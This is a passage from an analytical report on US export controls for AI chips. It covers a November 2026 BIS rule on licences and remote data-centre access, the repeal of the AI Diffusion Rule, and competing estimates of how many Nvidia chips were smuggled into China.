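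The detour may ease a conflict with Taiwan's planned ban on sending advanced chips to China. An H200 with a US licence goes from Taiwan to the United States first, so the Taiwanese exporter would not be shipping it directly to China. But the bill before Taiwan's legislature would also punish indirect exports, so its drafters would need to exempt goods that the US has licensed.

### How many have been sold

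The Commerce Department had approved nearly 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies by May 2026, but in July officials still described actual exports as "minimal". Approval doesn't oblige anyone to buy, and Gibson Dunn cites reports that Chinese authorities were discouraging private companies from buying the chips or even stopping shipments at the border. In November, The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) described the licensed H200 shipments only as "limited".

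Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China in the three months to October, according to its accounts. Even if all of that had come from H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, it would amount to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its second rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. Its text refers to "super intelligence" (SI) throughout because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents, but the chips are the same.

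The BIS press release (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS would normally draft such a rule itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the phrase as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

**Exports of AI chips to five more countries now need a licence.** Before November, exporters needed a licence to send controlled AI chips to more than 40 countries, including China. BIS has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the State Department or the White House. An earlier draft covered only Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China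 concerns*, a Bloomberg report from July 2025.

BIS decides applications for the five countries case by case. According to National Law Review, BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. So a Malaysian company's chance of getting servers depends partly on what Malaysian officials do.

The seller doesn't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. It must instead send BIS a monthly report giving the buyer and its parent, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An inspector would know from these reports how many chips to expect in an American company's Malaysian data centre, but not which ones, because the listed details don't include serial numbers.

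The exclusion is based on the assumption that American companies are safer buyers. But the alleged front in the Florida case was an American company, Janford Realtor of Tampa. A similar company might claim the exclusion for an affiliate in Malaysia. The seller would then have to report the sale, which would give investigators a name to check, but BIS could not refuse the sale beforehand.

In July 2026 BIS made a separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates, moving it into a more favoured group of countries but keeping the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for Emirati government agencies, approved companies and eight named US technology firms. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) quotes BIS as crediting the country's commitment to preventing diversion. The Abu Dhabi group G42 and its subsidiary Core42 got approval for only 270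 days, after which they must become US companies or apply again.

**Data centres with Chinese customers.** A company now needs a licence to send controlled AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. An operator reaches that limit with about 95 H100 servers or about 40 Blackwell B200 servers. BIS adds up the capacity of separate sites if they are networked to work as one.

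Before the rule, Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). BIS now also counts indirect access, which according to Holland & Knight includes renting computing power to a customer from outside China that is training AI models for a Chinese company.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on sites such as online shops and social media. The customer must use the chips for nothing else, and the company has to file a report to use the exemption. The same H100 can rank videos or train a language model, so BIS would need the data centre's own records to check how the chips are used.

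The requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a company in Beijing, it must get a licence for the change. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS's legal power to regulate this is doubtful. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the agency advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote use, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 but which had not become law. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a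 new statute.

BIS can answer that it still regulates the chips, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer even if nobody moves them. It calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls". Critics can reply that a chip rented to a new customer still does the same job for the same owner. Their argument is stronger on BIS's past advice, but a court case would be hard to win, as FedEx found.

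**Chip designers, foundries and packagers.** The 2025 foundry rule presumed that an advanced chip was an AI processor unless a trusted designer or packager vouched for it. BIS has now removed the packaging routes for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is based, in the five countries, China or the other countries that already needed licences. Companies need to check the locations of both the designer and its ultimate parent, because a designer in Germany with a parent in Singapore also loses these routes.

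BIS also requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packager ships a chip in the most powerful category for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a camera chip with 5 billion transistors, which TSMC makes and ASE packages in Taiwan. Before November, ASE could have confirmed that the chip was far below the transistor limit. Now the start-up must get BIS approval, or whoever ships the chip will probably need a licence, even though a camera chip has nothing to do with AI training. The rule lets BIS examine the designer, which matters if the designer is a front, as critics suspected Sophgo of being, but the burden falls mostly on honest firms.

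### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally removed from the EAR the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the Diffusion Rule's central measure as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

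It would have divided the world into three groups. Companies in the United States and 18 close partners, including Taiwan, Japan and Germany, could have bought chips with few restrictions. China and other embargoed countries would have remained almost entirely cut off. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and Poland, would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, equal to 50,000 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each. A data-centre operator that met strict security conditions could have applied for a separate allowance.

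Each buyer could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without needing a licence or being subject to the quota. A smuggler could have exploited this by buying through several companies. The November rule is stricter on this point in the five countries, where even the first chip needs a licence. It is much looser elsewhere, since Indian and Polish buyers no longer face the prospect of a quota.

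The Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models. It would have applied to weights that the developer kept secret, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This was the first US export control aimed directly at model weights. BIS has dropped it without a replacement.

### One order from Malaysia, before and after

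Suppose that a Malaysian cloud company with no foreign parent orders 100 servers from a Taiwanese maker that sells under its own brand. Each server contains eight H100s, so the order has a total TPP of

100 × 8 × 15,800 ≈ 12.6 million.

If the servers left Taiwan at the start of November 2026, they were subject to the EAR through the foreign direct product rule, but the maker normally needed no licence for Malaysia. It still had to check who owned the buyer. On 31 May, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) gives Malaysia and Singapore as examples. If the buyer really was Malaysian, the maker could ship the servers, and many lawyers would have advised that the buyer could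 then rent them to Chinese customers.

For servers leaving in December, the maker must apply to BIS for a licence and wait for a decision. If a US customer placed the order, that customer must apply instead. BIS can ask who will use the servers and whether the building has enough power for them, and it will consider Malaysia's record on export controls. The maker must also find out how the cloud company checks its customers. Servers already on their way when the rule took effect could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

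The other requirements the companies must meet depend on how many of the 100 servers the cloud company rents to a single customer, such as a company in Beijing.

| Servers rented to the Beijing company | TPP | Effect under BIS's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.1 million | Below the 12 million limit, so only the licence for Malaysia is necessary |
| 80 | 10.1 million | Still below the limit, but BIS regards the servers as supplied "for" a Chinese company, because it uses more than half of the computing power |
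| 100 | 12.6 million | Above the limit as well, so the new data-centre control also applies |

The share matters most in a small data centre, and the 12 million limit matters most in a large one. If the cloud company had 1,000 such servers and rented 100 to the Beijing company, that would be only a tenth of its capacity, but it would still need a licence because of the 12 million limit.

If the buyer were instead the Malaysian subsidiary of a US cloud company, the maker could ship without a licence and report the sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. Malaysia's own permit rule wouldn't affect any of these sales, because it applies only to chips leaving the country.

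### Reactions and changes since

Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote use would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal. The argument is that customers who can't rent American chips will turn to Chinese ones. That is a real risk in the long run, but Chinese companies still seem eager for Nvidia's chips. A few days before the rule came out, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres. If BIS refuses the licences that the data centres now need, the companies that succeeded will have gained only about three months.

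Taiwan's economics ministry called the rule an attempt to close possible gaps and promised to keep exchanging views with Washington, UDN reported. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such disclosures would partly make up for the lack of an import permit and help BIS check applications if Malaysia shared them. When the earlier draft became public in 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said clear and consistent policies were essential for the technology sector, and Thailand said it was waiting for details.

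Taiwanese investment analysts thought the rule loosened controls in one way and tightened them in three, with little overall effect on Taiwan's suppliers. udn's *美國 BIS 祭出 AI 新規 法人評估對台半導體供應鏈影響有限* reports that the largest foundries, packagers and server makers sell mainly to American cloud companies and approved chip designers. The analysts expected longer delivery times for Southeast Asian projects without an American customer, and higher costs from monthly reporting. They seem to have linked the reporting to the wrong projects, because the monthly reports are a condition of the exclusion for US companies. A server maker that sells only to American customers in Malaysia will not have to wait for licences but will have to file a report every month.

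Morrison Foerster advises companies to use the comment period to challenge the 12 million limit and the way BIS adds up linked sites. On 27 November BIS's home page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, listed no amendment, but BIS warned there that the instructions for companies claiming the US exclusion might change.

### Licences and foreign cooperation

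The licence requirement for the five countries makes some violations much easier to prove. Before November, US prosecutors usually had to show that a server sent to Malaysia or Thailand was meant for China, and the evidence was often in a foreign warehouse. Now sending a server to an ordinary Malaysian company without a licence is a violation, whatever happens to the server next. BIS can prove this from the seller's records and its own licensing database. Under this rule, the Super Micro managers would have needed to deceive BIS's licensing officers as well as their own compliance colleagues before Company-1 got its first server.

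To approve an application, though, BIS has to judge whether the buyer is genuine. An officer in Washington can read a lease and a customer list but can't tell from them whether the building has electricity, so someone has to visit, with the consent of the company and the host government. The licence requirement gives buyers a new reason to agree, because BIS can make inspections a condition of the licence and refuse the next application from a company that turns inspectors away. But BIS has few officers in the region, and they now have to check applications as well as past deliveries.

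Enforcing the control on remote use requires even more foreign help. Customs officers can't see a Chinese company log in to a server in Johor, and the data centre keeps the contracts, payment records and access records that would show it. BIS can require a US exporter to ask about these records, but the data centre supplies the answers. If the operator lies, investigators will probably need Malaysian police or regulators to obtain the originals, unless an employee or a bank provides them first.

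Smugglers can also switch to countries outside the five. In the Keelung case, Flying Tiger declared that the servers would stay in Taiwan, which isn't among the five, so Super Micro could still deliver them without a licence today. Flying Tiger would now need a licence to send servers on to Indonesia, but that requirement would hardly have stopped a company that allegedly broke US law by sending them to China. Eight of the servers went through Japan, which isn't among the five either. Taiwanese customs officers and the Coast Guard would still have to stop such shipments.

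## How many chips are diverted

There is no official public count of the controlled AI chips that reach China illegally, so researchers and journalists have made their own estimates from indictments, interviews with sellers, online advertisements and customs records. Some count chips, and others count dollars or computing power. The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. On this scale, Nvidia's B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, and the H20 about 0.15.

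### Counting sellers and sales

The first estimates were small. In an October 2023 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist guessed that a few hundred controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) put the 2024 figure at about 140,000.

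They modelled two routes. In the first, dealers in China buy modest quantities from resellers abroad through shell companies. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 such dealers in July 2024. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150, and that each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. As a rough check, the geometric middle of each range gives

75 dealers × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips a year.

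In the second route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips openly and send 40% to 99% of them on to China. The researchers estimated only a 20% chance that this route added to the number of chips diverted through the first in 2024.

The researchers also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 advertisements for controlled servers and 75 for single processor cards. Sellers who mentioned their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every advertisement gives a total of nearly 100,000 chips. But some of the advertisements were probably fake, and several brokers may have been offering the same machines. Grunewald and Fist treat the search mainly as proof that a market exists.

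In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. The Financial Times relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, converts that sum into about 24,000 chips.

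### Estimating the same flow twice

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. This figure excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is the average of two estimates, one based on the suppliers' end and the other on the market in China.

To estimate diversion from the suppliers' end, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two buyers, Megaspeed and a Super Micro customer called Company-1, account for nearly 90% of that computing power. The evidence for the Megaspeed figure is much weaker. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 processors, but Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites, and the list includes the 50,000 that were unaccounted for. Some of these could have been in storage or at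 a site that Nvidia hadn't visited, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

The total depends even more on the cases that nobody has found. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had detected between 10% and 80% of diversion, with 25% as the middle value, though a footnote gives 60% as the upper limit. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions really reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to determine which rate is right.

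To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, it adapted Grunewald and Fist's method of multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer, and assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers. Selling controlled chips is legal within China, so dealers can advertise and reporters can find them. The method gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the suppliers' end. The ranges around both estimates are so wide that they would overlap even if one estimate were badly wrong.

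The third study, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, is not fully independent of Grunewald and Fist's work, because it starts from their figure for 2024 and adds a simulation for 2025. Its central figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Super Micro indictment became public, and another large case could change it by a similar amount.

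Trade statistics provide a separate check. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Malaysian and Chinese records of the trade between the two countries, as summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have much more reason to deceive Malaysian customs than Chinese customs. However, two countries often record the same shipment differently. For example, China might list Malaysia as the country of origin for a server that Malaysia had recorded as an export to Singapore. Epoch AI claims only that the gap is consistent with smuggling.

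At the low end, C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, counted only chips mentioned in documents. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes in about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. It says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Central figure | Range |
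|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Chips smuggled into China | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | Value of chips sold in China | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | None given |
| ChinaTalk | Computing power smuggled, in H100-equivalents | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI | Computing power smuggled, in H100-equivalents | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
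| Epoch AI | Gap in Malaysian and Chinese server trade records | 2024 and 2025 | $3.2 billion | None given |

These figures can't be added together, because the Financial Times may have seen some of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. Both cover May 2025, and Super Micro's products were common on the black market.

### From dollars to chips in the Super Micro case

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. If a server with eight chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000, the number of chips is between

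$2.5 billion ÷ $500,000 × 8 = 40,000

and

$2.5 billion ÷ $300,000 × 8 ≈ 67,000.

That is 5,000 to 8,300 servers. The higher price is roughly what buyers in China paid. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* reports that the Financial Times found eight-chip B200 systems selling for up to $489,000, about 50% more than similar products cost in the United States. Company-1 bought directly from the manufacturer, so it would have paid closer to the American price, which works out to about $326,000. The B300 servers in the Keelung case cost a little over $300,000 each, and H100 servers cost less.

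The larger count is therefore more plausible, and may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips, half H100s and half B200s, which implies a price of $250,000 per server. That mix averages 1.75 H100-equivalents per chip, so the 80,000 chips are equivalent to about 140,000 H100s.

But those are purchases, and the only diverted amount that prosecutors specify is $510 million, which would buy 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or 8,000 to 14,000 chips, at the same prices. The indictment also alleges that most of what Company-1 ordered went to China, so Epoch AI assumed that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Liaw's trial may narrow that range if prosecutors produce shipping records for the rest of the servers.

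### China's other sources of computing power

ChinaTalk's article adds up all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Its figures are in H100-equivalents and mostly run to the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
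| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

If 40,000 to 67,000 chips went from Company-1 to China, they were equivalent to 70,000 to 117,000 H100s, or 15% to 25% of everything China had bought legally, but only 2.5% to 4% of the total. Under Epoch AI's higher estimate for all smuggling, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the computing power in China.

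The third row includes another kind of diversion. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and 650,000 of its 910C, which uses two dies, so Huawei needed at least 1.9 million dies. TSMC made an estimated 2 to 3 million dies to Sophgo's design, which could therefore account for most of Huawei's 700,000 H100-equivalents. Those dies may have given China more computing power than all the smuggled servers in ChinaTalk's estimate.

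H100-equivalents are an imperfect unit. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the H20 has fast memory and runs trained AI models better than that figure suggests. Chinese processors may also perform worse than their makers claim.

The balance may have changed since. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 879,000 chips for China by May 2026. If all of them were H200s and all arrived, they would add more computing power than two years of smuggling did, by Epoch AI's central estimate. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power could reduce the largest amount in the table. Chinese factories probably could not make up for such a reduction soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

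### Nvidia's doubts

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in 3DTested's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. He has since acknowledged that some chips reached China, so the dispute is now about how many did and how useful they are.

Nvidia's refusal to support smuggled systems makes them less useful, but Chinese dealers offer their own testing and after-sales support, according to DIGITIMES. Failures also seem manageable for small buyers. At the rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a company with 5,000 chips would have to replace about 23 a year, and it could buy spares.

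Training a leading AI model is harder without Nvidia's help, because it can take tens of thousands of chips working together, and a fault in the network or software can stop many of them at once. A university that wants six servers doesn't have this problem. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how usable smuggled chips are in clusters that large, or how well outside engineers can repair them.

Prices are also evidence that the servers work. Grunewald and Fist found that, in reports up to 2024, smuggled chips typically sold for about 1.3 times the manufacturer's price, a premium buyers would be unlikely to pay for machines they couldn't use. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that China had plenty of working ones, though many had entered legally before the controls tightened.

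Critics of Nvidia's position also point to how easy the chips were to buy. A distributor quoted in the Financial Times's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* compares the trade to a seafood market and says, "There's no shortage." The price of an eight-chip B200 system fell from over 4 million yuan in May 2025 to between 3 million and 3.5 million by July. Arpu's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* reports that an older H200 server sold for around $250,000, only a modest premium.

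Low prices show that supply was ample for the demand, but not how large either was. Some of the largest customers may have bought few smuggled chips because they could legally rent chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes a Chinese company that carried its data to Malaysia by hand to train a model on rented servers. If many companies did the same, a few thousand smuggled servers could have been enough to keep prices down.

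Evidence about individual deals is better for judging scale than figures for demand. *Written Testimony*, which Gregory Allen gave to a House committee, cites interviews by The Information with people in eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Together, those deals were worth at least $800 million by mid-2024, before the largest alleged shipments. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres, but the plans don't show that the chips were delivered.

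### Making smuggling expensive

No customs service stops all smuggling, so supporters of the controls can also reasonably judge enforcement by whether Chinese companies get fewer chips, later and at a higher price. A company that pays 50% more per chip gets a third fewer chips for the same money. If Flying Tiger's alleged profits are accurate, its Chinese customers paid nearly twice the original price in early 2026, so they got about half as many chips for the same money.

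By this test, the results up to 2025 were mixed. Buyers of smuggled chips paid a premium but faced little delay, because smugglers delivered in weeks during 2024. A small buyer could therefore still get chips by paying more. The controls did more to limit the largest projects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* judged it unlikely that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the big American cloud companies. By Epoch AI's count, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips.

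However, a higher price also rewards smugglers. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smuggling 100,000 chips a year at a 30% premium would bring in about $900 million in gross profit, more than 16 times what BIS spent on export enforcement in 2024. A rising premium shows that enforcement is working if the cause is smugglers facing prison or losing shipments, but if more customers want the chips, it makes smuggling more profitable. Supporters of this test would also need to say in advance how large a premium or delay counts as success, or almost any result could satisfy it.

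### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a random sample of chips already sold abroad. Every current estimate starts from discovered cases and depends on a guess about how many remain hidden, which a random sample would avoid. Suppose a region had received 500,000 controlled chips, and BIS picked 1,000 at random by serial number and asked the owners to prove where the chips were. If 50 couldn't be found, about 5% of the region's chips would be missing, give or take about 1.4 percentage points, or 18,000 to 32,000 chips. Investigators would still need to find out how many of those were in China and how many were lost, broken or in storage.

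An independently verified count of the processors Megaspeed has commissioned would also help, because the missing ones make up nearly 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If all 50,000 were found, the total from known cases would fall sharply, weakening one of the main reasons to believe the higher estimates.

To test whether smuggled chips are useful, researchers would need to know how often the servers in China break down, how long repairs take and how many chips their owners can run together. Comparing rental prices for identical chips inside and outside China would show part of this, since customers stop paying for servers that don't work.

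To test whether enforcement has raised the cost of smuggling, researchers need prices, delivery times and quantities for the same period. If enforcement has become more effective since the arrests and the November 2026 rule, smuggled servers should cost more, take longer to arrive and sell in smaller numbers. A fall in sales alone wouldn't prove that enforcement had improved, because Chinese companies would also buy fewer smuggled chips if they could get licensed H200s or better Chinese processors.
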